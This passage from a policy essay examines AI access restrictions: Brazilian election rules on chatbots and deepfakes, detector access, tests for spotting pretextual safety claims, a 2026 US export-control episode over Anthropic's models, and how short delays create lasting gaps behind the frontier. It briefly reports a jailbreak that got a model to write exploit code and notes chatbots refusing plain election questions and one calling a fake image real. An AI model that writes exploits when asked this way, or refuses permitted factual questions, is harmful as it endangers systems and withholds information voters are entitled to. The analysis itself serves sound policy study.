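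After the election, OpenAI loosened the restriction but did not end it. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to OpenAI's Custom Voices, but only for "eligible customers", who had to go through the company's sales staff. A continuing restriction makes sense because fraudsters clone voices outside election periods too. But fraud is a different reason from the election, and it calls for a check that the speaker has consented. A person who is losing their voice to illness could pass that check easily, but may have no contact on the sales staff.

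### Who gets the detectors

Newsrooms, fact-checkers and election bodies have the strongest claim to access. A local radio station that receives a damaging recording of a candidate two days before the vote has to decide quickly whether the recording is genuine. It needs a detector that works in its language, and often an ordinary model that can translate hours of speeches and search them for the claim made in the recording.

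Detectors have a poor record outside standard English, though much of the evidence is old. OpenAI's text detector of January 2023 recognised only 26% of AI-written English passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI said the detector did significantly worse in other languages, and withdrew it within six months. In a Stanford study the same year, seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made almost no such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors are probably better, but a newsroom that works in Hausa can't rely on that until someone tests them in Hausa.

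Chatbots are a poor substitute for fact-checkers. In March 2026, AFP's fact-checkers established that a picture of the Brazilian candidate Flávio Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation was fake. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that X's chatbot Grok called the picture real and gave a date for the supposed meeting.

Good detectors of synthetic media are often hard to get. In 2024 OpenAI built one that caught about 98% of images from its own generator, DALL-E 3, but only 5% to 10% of those from other companies' models. At first, OpenAI let only research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits apply for access, so a small commercial newspaper would not have qualified.

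Developers reply that open detectors help forgers, who can adjust a fake until the detector passes it. This is true of detectors that rely on hidden clues, but keeping a detector secret protects it less than it seems to. Krishna and colleagues (2023) cut one detector's success rate from 70% to 5% by running AI-written text through a paraphrasing model that had not been trained using that detector. A hosted detector with a daily limit on checks would be a reasonable compromise, because a newsroom might check a few dozen files a day, while a forger searching for weaknesses needs many more attempts. Developers could also publish older detectors so that universities can adapt them to neglected languages.

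The shortage has legal consequences in Brazil. *Resolução Nº 23.755* (2026), from the country's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof when it would be too hard for the accuser to show that content is synthetic. The person who posted it must then explain how they used AI and prove that the information is true. This rule is fair to a candidate targeted by a sophisticated fake, but harsh on someone with a genuine recording and no expert to vouch for it. The resolution also lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities for forensic help, which would make the rule safer if the accused can use that help too.

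### What free-speech law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far a government can restrict AI to stop falsehoods. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that courts will probably treat text from a language model as the speech of the person who used it. They find no precedent for restricting speech merely because it is misinformation. A ban on speech before publication, called a *prior restraint*, is presumptively unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, which makes their doubts more credible. But they think a licensing scheme for model releases could survive in court if it had proper procedures, and that model weights probably aren't protected speech.

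In 2024, California passed a law against materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. A man who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. Satire was the difficulty, because the law required makers of parodies to attach a prominent label.

The First Amendment restricts only governments, so companies can decide what their own models refuse to do. An American developer could therefore bar its chatbot from discussing politics altogether, though Congress almost certainly couldn't order it to do so.

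### A ban on political topics before an election

A resolution that Brazil's electoral court adopted in March 2026 forbids AI providers to rank or recommend candidates, express opinions about them, or favour or disfavour anyone "directly or indirectly", even if a user asks. A chatbot may still explain how to vote and what each candidate proposes. The resolution is therefore narrower than a ban on discussing politics for three months before an election, which a government might impose in the name of preventing disinformation.

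The court based the rule on "algorithmic interference" in voters' choices, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is true, which is a considerable strength. Free-expression groups had asked for such a rule. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcomed it in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* because voters receive chatbot answers in private, where nobody else can spot errors or unequal treatment.

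The words "directly or indirectly" are its weakness. Caparroz (2026) reports in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* that chatbots named President Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both, but cautions that this is no sign of political preference. A strict judge might still call it prioritising. Exame's *O que acontece ao perguntar em quem votar para a IA?* (2026) describes another test, with more than 100,000 prompts, in which chatbots gave almost no guidance when they were given only a voter's age, income and education, but named a specific candidate in about one answer in five when they were given a broad set of the voter's political views. Telling a supporter of privatisation which candidate wants to privatise is arguably a recommendation, but it's also the information the voter asked for.

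A provider that fears a fine will be tempted to refuse every election question, but refusals can also favor some candidates. During São Paulo's 2024 mayoral race, Google's Gemini declined to say who Guilherme Boulos and Tabata Amaral were but described four of their rivals, according to Folhapress' *Nova regra do TSE proíbe ChatGPT de privilegiar candidatos* (2026). In September 2026, researchers put 22 questions to four chatbots in a study that OpenAI paid for. Correio Braziliense's *Apesar de problemas, plataformas de IA tem cumprido normas do TSE* (2026) gives refusal rates from 63.6% for Gemini to 90.9% for Claude and Grok. The researchers asked questions such as whom the AI would vote for, so the rates don't show how often chatbots refuse to state plain facts. Researchers should measure that too, to find out whether the rule leads chatbots to withhold answers it allows.

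The same resolution bans new synthetic content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image or voice, even if labeled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. A good argument for the ban is that nobody can rebut a forgery the night before an election. But it also covers obvious cartoons, and Boselli and colleagues list it among their concerns.

Four facts would best show whether the ban in the imagined case is protection or censorship. The first is whether it covers the government's own record. A model that can't recommend a candidate can still tell voters that unemployment rose, but a ban on discussing politics would prevent even that, which protects whoever is in office. The second is whether the people who made the rule are competing in the election. Brazil's rule came from a court, after public hearings and 326 suggestions. However, the court had earlier barred Flávio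 Bolsonaro's father from office for spreading falsehoods about the voting system, and his supporters may not regard it as neutral.

It also matters whether the ban applies equally to every provider and party, and whether outsiders can check that it does. In October the court gave Meta 24 hours to show that it was treating the presidential campaigns equally, after Lula's campaign complained that the company had limited the reach of his posts. Meta blamed technical errors, and voters had no way to check whether that was true. Finally, someone must be able to challenge the ban and get a ruling before polling day, while voters can still use the information it kept from them.

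Brazil's chatbot rule does fairly well on these points and probably counts as protection, though it has a vague clause that needs narrowing. The imagined ban fails on the first point alone. If the government feared false polling dates or forged confessions, it could forbid those and still let voters ask a chatbot what the government had done.

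## When a safety reason is a pretext

A government that stops chatbots from discussing politics before an election may fear forged recordings or well-informed voters, and it will probably give the same reason in either case. A *pretext* is a stated reason that doesn't explain the decision. Calling a safety reason a pretext is therefore a claim about causes, namely that whoever imposed the restriction would have done so even without the danger.

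People often use the word "pretext" more loosely. A developer may keep a model's weights private both because criminals could misuse them and because customers pay for access. The safety reason is still genuine if it helped produce the decision. Officials who overestimate a model's danger are mistaken, but they are still giving their real reason. A sound rule can also acquire a new purpose. Suppose a government withholds a model from foreign hospitals because its safeguards don't work yet. Once they work, the government may keep the rule because access has become useful in trade talks, and safety is then no longer the reason for it.

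The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting-rights law. Internal documents showed he had wanted the question from early in his term, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. It also said that judges can't reject an official's stated reason merely because he also had unstated ones. The judges could check Ross's explanation against internal documents, which people shut out of an AI model rarely have.

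### Bootleggers, Baptists and emergencies

Sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule without meeting. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they removed legal competition for a day. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

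Nobody in Yandle's story has to lie, and the Baptists may be right about alcohol. Self-interested supporters often influence a rule's details more than its aim. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler gave a well-known example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). In the late 1970s, American regulators required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Many plants could have cut pollution more cheaply by buying cleaner coal from western states. The rule protected eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur, and environmental groups supported it too. Pollution was a real problem, but it doesn't explain why regulators ruled out the cheaper remedy.

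AI policy can produce similar coalitions. A researcher who fears engineered viruses and a company that sells vetted access to a biology model may both want restrictions on open-weight rivals. The researcher may still be right, but the company's interest is a reason to check whether the rule covers more than the danger requires.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) how a reason can escape that kind of checking through a process they call *securitisation*. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and claims that only emergency measures can deal with it. If the audience agrees, leaders can do things that people would normally contest, such as keeping their reasons secret or skipping consultation.

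The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, and an official can securitise an issue sincerely. Securitisation is therefore not evidence of a pretext, but it makes one harder to discover. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, applies the idea to frontier AI and warns that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security. Some of these decisions do need secrecy, because publishing a working attack would help attackers. But this usually justifies withholding only the technical details rather than the whole reason for a restriction.

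### What self-interest proves

The argument that a safety reason may be a pretext has three premises:

1. Whoever restricts a capability may gain from excluding others.
2. Outsiders can't check how dangerous the capability is.
3. If a safety claim benefits the person who makes it and nobody can check it, it may go further than the evidence or outlast the danger.

Outsiders should therefore give such a claim less weight than the same claim from someone with nothing to gain.

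The first premise is truer of some restrictions than others. A developer that withholds its own product usually loses sales, so Anthropic's safety reason for holding back Mythos Preview is more credible than one given for rules that burden only a rival. Withholding can still bring publicity, as OpenAI's critics said about GPT-2. The second premise is only partly true of frontier models, because outside organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR test some of them. But they usually need the developer's permission, and a restriction leaves fewer other people able to repeat their work.

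The third premise can hold even if everyone is honest. A company that runs twenty tests can sincerely consider the most alarming one the most important. Officials may also favor restriction because the public will blame them for an attack but probably won't notice research that never happened.

A developer's self-interested safety warning is weaker evidence the more often the developer raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in five has a dangerous capability and the developer always reports it. If the developer also raises false alarms for 10% of harmless models, a warning raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 71%. If it does so for 60% of them, a warning raises the probability to only about 29%. If it calls every model dangerous, the probability stays at 20%.

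The main objection to the pretext argument is that a bad motive doesn't make a restriction unjustified. A company that asks the government to ban a rival's virus-design tool may be greedy and also right. Even a completely untrustworthy warning leaves the probability of danger unchanged. If the case for restricting the tool is sound, lifting the ban because its sponsor profits would expose people to harm.

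The objection shows that a self-serving restriction isn't necessarily unjustified, but it doesn't restore the credibility of a claim that nobody can check. The pretext argument still gives outsiders a good reason to demand independent evidence and to look hardest at the parts of a rule that benefit whoever wrote it. Hiding the real reason for a restriction also wrongs the people it excludes, even if the restriction is justified, because they can't answer or remedy a concern that nobody has told them about.

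### Five tests that need no mind-reading

If safety explains a restriction, the restriction should look roughly like one designed by a person who cared only about safety. Outsiders can check this by asking:

- Does the rule cover the people and uses that create the danger, and leave out those that don't?
- Do other systems that pose the same risk face the same rule?
- Could a milder measure have given about the same protection?
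- Has the restrictor published evidence of the danger, or shown it to someone independent if publishing it would be unsafe?
- Has the restrictor said what would end the restriction, and does it lift the restriction when that happens?

These tests are fallible, because an honest official in a hurry could fail several of them and a clever official with a pretext could pass most. A failure is more suspicious if it persists after the restrictor has had time to correct it. Failures are also more suspicious if they all benefit the restrictor, because honest mistakes should sometimes hurt it.

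This problem is older in trade law, because governments often protect domestic producers with rules that are supposedly about health or the environment. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government restrict trade to protect life or health, among other aims. But it forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same conditions and any "disguised restriction on international trade".

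Brazil failed this test in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres collect water, where mosquitoes that spread dengue can breed. The appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health. But Brazil exempted countries in its own trade bloc, and its courts let importers bring in used tyres. Neither exception was related to the health risk, so Brazil lost because of how it applied the ban, and the judges didn't have to decide whether it secretly wanted to protect its tyre industry.

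Governments get much more freedom when they cite security. GATT's Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other international emergencies. When Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods in transit, Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that argument and held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists. A government may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least a plausible way to protect them. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting. The panel still ruled for Russia because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

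| Test | Article XX, for health measures | The 2019 panel, for security measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit | The measure must contribute to its aim, and exceptions must relate to that aim | The measure must be a plausible way to protect the stated interest |
| Equal treatment | No arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination | No separate test |
| Milder means | A reasonably available, less restrictive measure can defeat the defence | The government decides what is necessary |
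| Evidence | The government must prove its defence | The panel checks that the emergency exists, and the government must explain its interest |
| Readiness to lift | No general time limit | The government must act during the emergency |

The panel's standard seems too weak for AI access, since a ban on nearly anyone could be a plausible way to protect something. Its rule about explanation is more useful, because it would require a specific explanation for an AI restriction imposed in peacetime. But it may be hard to get a powerful government to accept the standard. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that steel and aluminium tariffs were security measures. The United States denied that the WTO could review such a claim and appealed to the WTO's appeal court, which had no judges.

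### Eighteen days in June 2026

The tests can be applied to the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

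The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers who relied on Fable.

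In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak for the model. The report came from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws.

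Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 still required a licence. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

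Published accounts disagree about what happened to Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates its limited return to 30 June, while Chatham House presumed on 2 July, in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), that the European Union had regained access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) resolves most of the disagreement. The company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the approval of 26 June. Four days later, the export controls on both models had ended, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other American and international partners.

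The EU was among those still waiting for Mythos on 1 July, when a European Commission spokesman was looking forward to talks about getting it, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was also limited to vetted partners when it came out in September, but vetting had been Anthropic's own policy before the government stepped in.

### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

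Lutnick's ban on foreigners inside the United States depended on the *deemed-export* doctrine. Under this American export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same office is exporting it to India. The rule doesn't treat US permanent residents as foreign nationals.

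It is doubtful that a model's answer releases technology in this sense. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover a program's object code, the version that computers run, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make answering prompts an export.

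Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but banned nationals of every foreign country. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

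An article in Lawfare, written before the letter was public, found the order's likely legal framework at least plausible on its face. Even a poor legal basis isn't good evidence of pretext. The same administration had rescinded a rule in 2025 that would have covered model weights, so officials who believed they faced an emergency had no law designed for it.

### Was the directive a pretext?

The government had a respectable case for acting. Only Fable's safeguards stop the public from using Mythos's skill at writing exploits. An official who hears that one bypass works can't quickly find out whether a worse one exists. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls this case persuasive, because stopping the export first and judging the merits later is the cautious choice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thought the directive foolish, argues in *Fable 6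 The Return of the King* that officials were nonetheless reacting to a real capability.

Critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had made Anthropic the first American company to be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, wrote that a government with such powers needs officials who don't use them "to punish enemies", which implies that the government was retaliating. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, though officials could have overstated it by honest mistake.

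The directive is poorly matched to its stated safety purpose. In Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026), Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov argue that the danger lies in the capability and its misuse, regardless of the user's nationality. The directive's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a French safety researcher at Anthropic. A nationality rule might be a crude way to keep the model from Chinese or Russian intelligence, but that doesn't explain a ban on Canadians. The second letter looks like a partial admission of this problem, since it restored access for foreign employees of approved organisations.

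Lutnick's decision to free Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards, fits the stated concern fairly well. Mythos 5 was going to vetted organisations, while anyone could use Fable 5, so a flaw in the public safeguards mattered more for Fable 5. This doesn't explain why the first letter covered Mythos 5 at all.

Whether the government treated AI companies equally is harder to judge. Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government issued no similar order for GPT-5.5. It could reply that the demonstration was only a warning sign, and that a wider jailbreak of Fable 5 would expose abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to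 the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The request weakens the theory that officials were only after Anthropic, although OpenAI received it before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after its own.

The government had milder options. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government could have demanded that fix with a short deadline, or limited the licence requirement to the countries named in the rule it cited. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, it did try something milder on 12 June, when officials told Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily and the company refused. But officials allowed only hours before turning to export controls, and a voluntary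 shutdown would have excluded users just as completely.

The government also published no evidence. Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence at first, and the public knows the directive's wording because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Nearly everything known about the jailbreak therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it sound minor. Anthropic is also the source for the statement that the Commerce Department's own testers found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The comparison with other models is easier to trust, because Anthropic named the models and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

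The controls ended after only 18 days, which is the best evidence against the theory that the government wanted to keep foreigners out. It is weaker evidence against the theory that officials wanted power over Anthropic, because Lutnick lifted the controls in return for commitments and reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. However, the commitments he listed do concern safety. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. None of the commitments required it to concede its dispute with the Pentagon.

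The directive was probably a hurried and badly designed response to a concern that officials really held. Hostility towards Anthropic may have made them quicker to choose an order over a negotiated repair, which would make this a case of mixed motives. The public evidence doesn't show that the safety concern was a pretext, and showing that would require internal documents like those in the census case.

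There is more reason to suspect a pretext in the delays that followed. According to Axios, frontier models are becoming a way for the United States to influence its allies, whose access now depends on how they can help it win the AI race. If officials delayed European agencies' access to Mythos 5 to gain an advantage in other negotiations, the jailbreak was no longer the reason for excluding them. Some of the delay may also have been due to ordinary vetting.

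### Hidden limits on suspected copying

Anthropic had itself launched Fable 5 with undisclosed limits on users it suspected of copying the model. It apologised on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter.

Limits on copying serve both safety and profit. A rival can train its own model on Fable's answers without adding Fable's safeguards, and the copy also competes with the original. Anthropic had often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities by querying its models systematically, so the danger isn't invented. But the company would have a commercial reason to stop them even if the copies were harmless, so its motives are mixed at best.

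The secrecy is much harder to defend than the limits. A researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts to test a model may look like someone copying it, and she can't report the mistake if nobody tells her about the limit. She may even publish results in which she mistakes the limit's effects for Fable's normal behavior. Anthropic could answer that a warning would help copiers adjust their methods. That is a fair reason to hide exactly what triggers a limit, but not to hide that such limits exist. Fable already told users in Anthropic's apps when a classifier sent their request to a weaker model, so Anthropic had a milder method in the same product.

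Anthropic's quick apology is some evidence that it is willing to correct a rule. The apology doesn't show how many of the affected users were really copying the model, which an outsider would need to know to judge how well the limits fitted the danger.

### Do laboratories promote safety rules to hold off rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that companies bend public rules to serve themselves. Critics accused OpenAI of the same thing in 2023, after Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the government, so his side also has supporters with a financial interest.

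The charge is economically plausible. Testing a model, documenting the results and employing security staff cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could stop a small one from competing. Rules that require developers to monitor users or recall a model hurt open-weight developers most, because they can't do either. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, but equal rules can still be a heavier burden for a company that hasn't already paid to meet them.

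The companies' record on bills gives the charge less support. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic first asked for weaker provisions, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder law, SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to start-ups below that threshold, so endorsing the law was a poor way to keep small rivals out. Anthropic could still have hoped to burden its large rivals or to prevent stricter laws.

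Standards that companies write for themselves deserve closer attention, because no legislature sets their thresholds. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion would help prevent another directive like Lutnick's, since a jailbreak that only reproduces what weaker models can do would get a low score. But companies that sell frontier models would be deciding which flaws in those models count as serious. They gain when jailbreaks of their own models score low and jailbreaks of their rivals' models score high, so the ratings would be much more credible if someone outside the group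 could repeat them.

Stamos thinks the episode helped Chinese rivals. He expects the stricter safeguards to make American models less useful for security work outside the trusted group, and to drive companies that build security products towards Chinese models. Mowshowitz considers this exaggerated, because he expects the safeguards to become less obstructive and American models to stay ahead. If Stamos is even partly right, restrictions that protect a laboratory from small domestic competitors can also send its customers to foreign ones, so overstating the danger is commercially risky.

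## How a temporary restriction becomes lasting exclusion

Exclusion is *lasting* when it keeps someone from a capability, or from the current frontier, after the safety reason has lapsed or with no foreseeable end. The US government's controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, and it is hard to identify anyone they permanently excluded. Repeated short delays could do more harm. If every new model goes to approved users first and to everyone else a few months later, people outside the approved group always work with an older model, even though each restriction is short.

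### Three things called permanent

Critics who call an AI restriction permanent may mean that nobody will ever lift the rule. A permanent rule can be harmless, such as one that stops a chatbot from explaining how to release a pathogen in a city.

Lasting exclusion may also mean that some people never get the capability, even if the restriction is lifted. A clinic that is approved after three years may still lack the staff to use the tool. If a developer removes a skill from every open-weight model it publishes, users of those models have no one to ask for it.

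Or they may mean that outsiders will stay the same distance behind the frontier. Outsiders eventually get everything the insiders have now, but by then the insiders have something better.

The effect of a constant lag depends on whom the outsiders compete with. A laboratory that studies Lassa fever gets its answers a few months late, which is bad for patients who fall ill in those months, but another laboratory's newer model doesn't make the virus more dangerous. A hospital is at a disadvantage only if its attackers have better models than it does. A start-up that competes with approved companies, or a country that competes with others for industry or military strength, is worse off because it always has the older tool.

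### How short delays add up to a constant gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a party can use only open-weight models, which trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, as Epoch AI found. Its distance from the frontier is then

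gap = rate of progress × lag = 15 × 4/12 = 5 points

Five points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A year later, the party's best model and the frontier will both have gained 15 points, so the gap will still be 5 points.

When Epoch AI measured the gap directly, it found 8 points rather than 5, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. Much of the difference probably comes from the generous definition of catching up behind the 5-point estimate. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those estimates. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months, or 7.5 points at 15 points a year. Five points is therefore a low estimate. Even 8 may be too low, because open models tend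 to do worse on private tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

The gap also varies widely around the average. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it scored about 10 points below Fable 5, according to Epoch AI. A month later Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within about 5 points. Over a longer period the gap looks fairly stable. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The frontier rose by about 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Fable 5, so users of open models now have far more capable models but are still about as far behind.

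The formula also means that the same delay leaves outsiders further behind when progress speeds up. At the old rate of 8 points a year, a four-month delay left them less than 3 points behind. A gatekeeper who kept to that delay as progress sped up would have nearly doubled the gap.

### When the gap grows and when it closes

The calculation assumes that outsiders improve as fast as insiders. That may be wrong if they build AI systems themselves, because a good model helps its users write code, run experiments and train the next model. Insiders then have a better tool and also progress faster. The table starts from a 5-point gap, assumes that the frontier rises by 15 points a year, and uses invented rates for the outsiders.

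| Outsiders' progress | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 points a year | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 15 points a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 18 points a year | 2 | Closed after 20 months | Closed |

In the first row, the outsiders' lag grows from four months to about eleven in three years, though nobody tightens a restriction. Limits on AI development skills, like those in Anthropic's November models, differ from most others because they could also slow the companies trying to catch up with Anthropic if it keeps the full skills for its own researchers.

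Outsiders can narrow the gap by copying, since reproducing a known result takes fewer resources than discovering it. They can train on a leading model's answers, read published research or hire people who have worked at the frontier. But they have less to copy as they get closer, so copying alone rarely puts anyone ahead. The gap also shrinks if the frontier slows down. Epoch AI found a rate of 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. At that rate, a four-month lag would equal only 2 points.

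For many uses, the gap stops being important much earlier, because the user needs only a certain level of ability. Once an open model can reliably translate a patient's letter, a hospital using it for that loses little if a restricted model is better at mathematics. The gap stays important in contests such as attack and defence, where each side's success depends on how good the other is.

### What keeps a rule in place

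A rule without an end date stays in force until someone acts to repeal it. If critics have a one-in-five chance each year of getting a rule repealed, the rule has a 41% chance of surviving four years, even if the danger passed in the first month. An end date would instead require the rule's supporters to act to keep it.

Vetting adds another obstacle, because applicants have to show that they can be trusted with a capability they have never used. Approved companies add to their record of safe use every month, but outsiders can't start one because the restriction keeps them from using the model. Some requirements are also nearly impossible to meet by argument. For example, Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and a company in an authoritarian country can hardly prove that its government will never do so.

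Thresholds can also prolong a restriction if nobody revises them. In October 2026 the Chinese government published draft export rules that would require a licence for a model's core technology if the model passes any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes them:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. The figure comes from an American executive order of 2023, and no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October.
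- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised skill or usage.

A fixed size limit covers more models as ordinary models grow. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so a limit that covers only a few very large models today could soon cover most leading releases, including harmless ones. The top-ten rule, by contrast, stops restricting a model once ten others have overtaken it, but it always restricts the current top ten. Applied alone, it would produce the constant distance described above.

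The people who gain from a restriction are also easier to organise than those who lose. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a small group each have a lot to gain from political action, while members of a large group each gain too little to bother. Approved users of a restricted model know they have an advantage over their competitors, but a small company without access may never find out what the model would have done for it. Developers' support for restriction is less predictable, because they earn money from vetted access but give up sales to everyone else.

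### What ends a restriction

A restriction on one company's model may stay in force but stop excluding people once they can get the same capability elsewhere, often soonest from a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so its release didn't give everyone the capability, but Anthropic could no longer decide alone who got it. Exclusion can also create rivals. The French company Mistral began developing its own model after European banks were left without Mythos.

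Computing also gets cheaper. A 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models released up to a year earlier. A company that can't get or afford a hosted frontier model can therefore run a comparable one on its own machine within about a year.

Open weights have the most lasting effect, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on the short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. From these results, AISI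 estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

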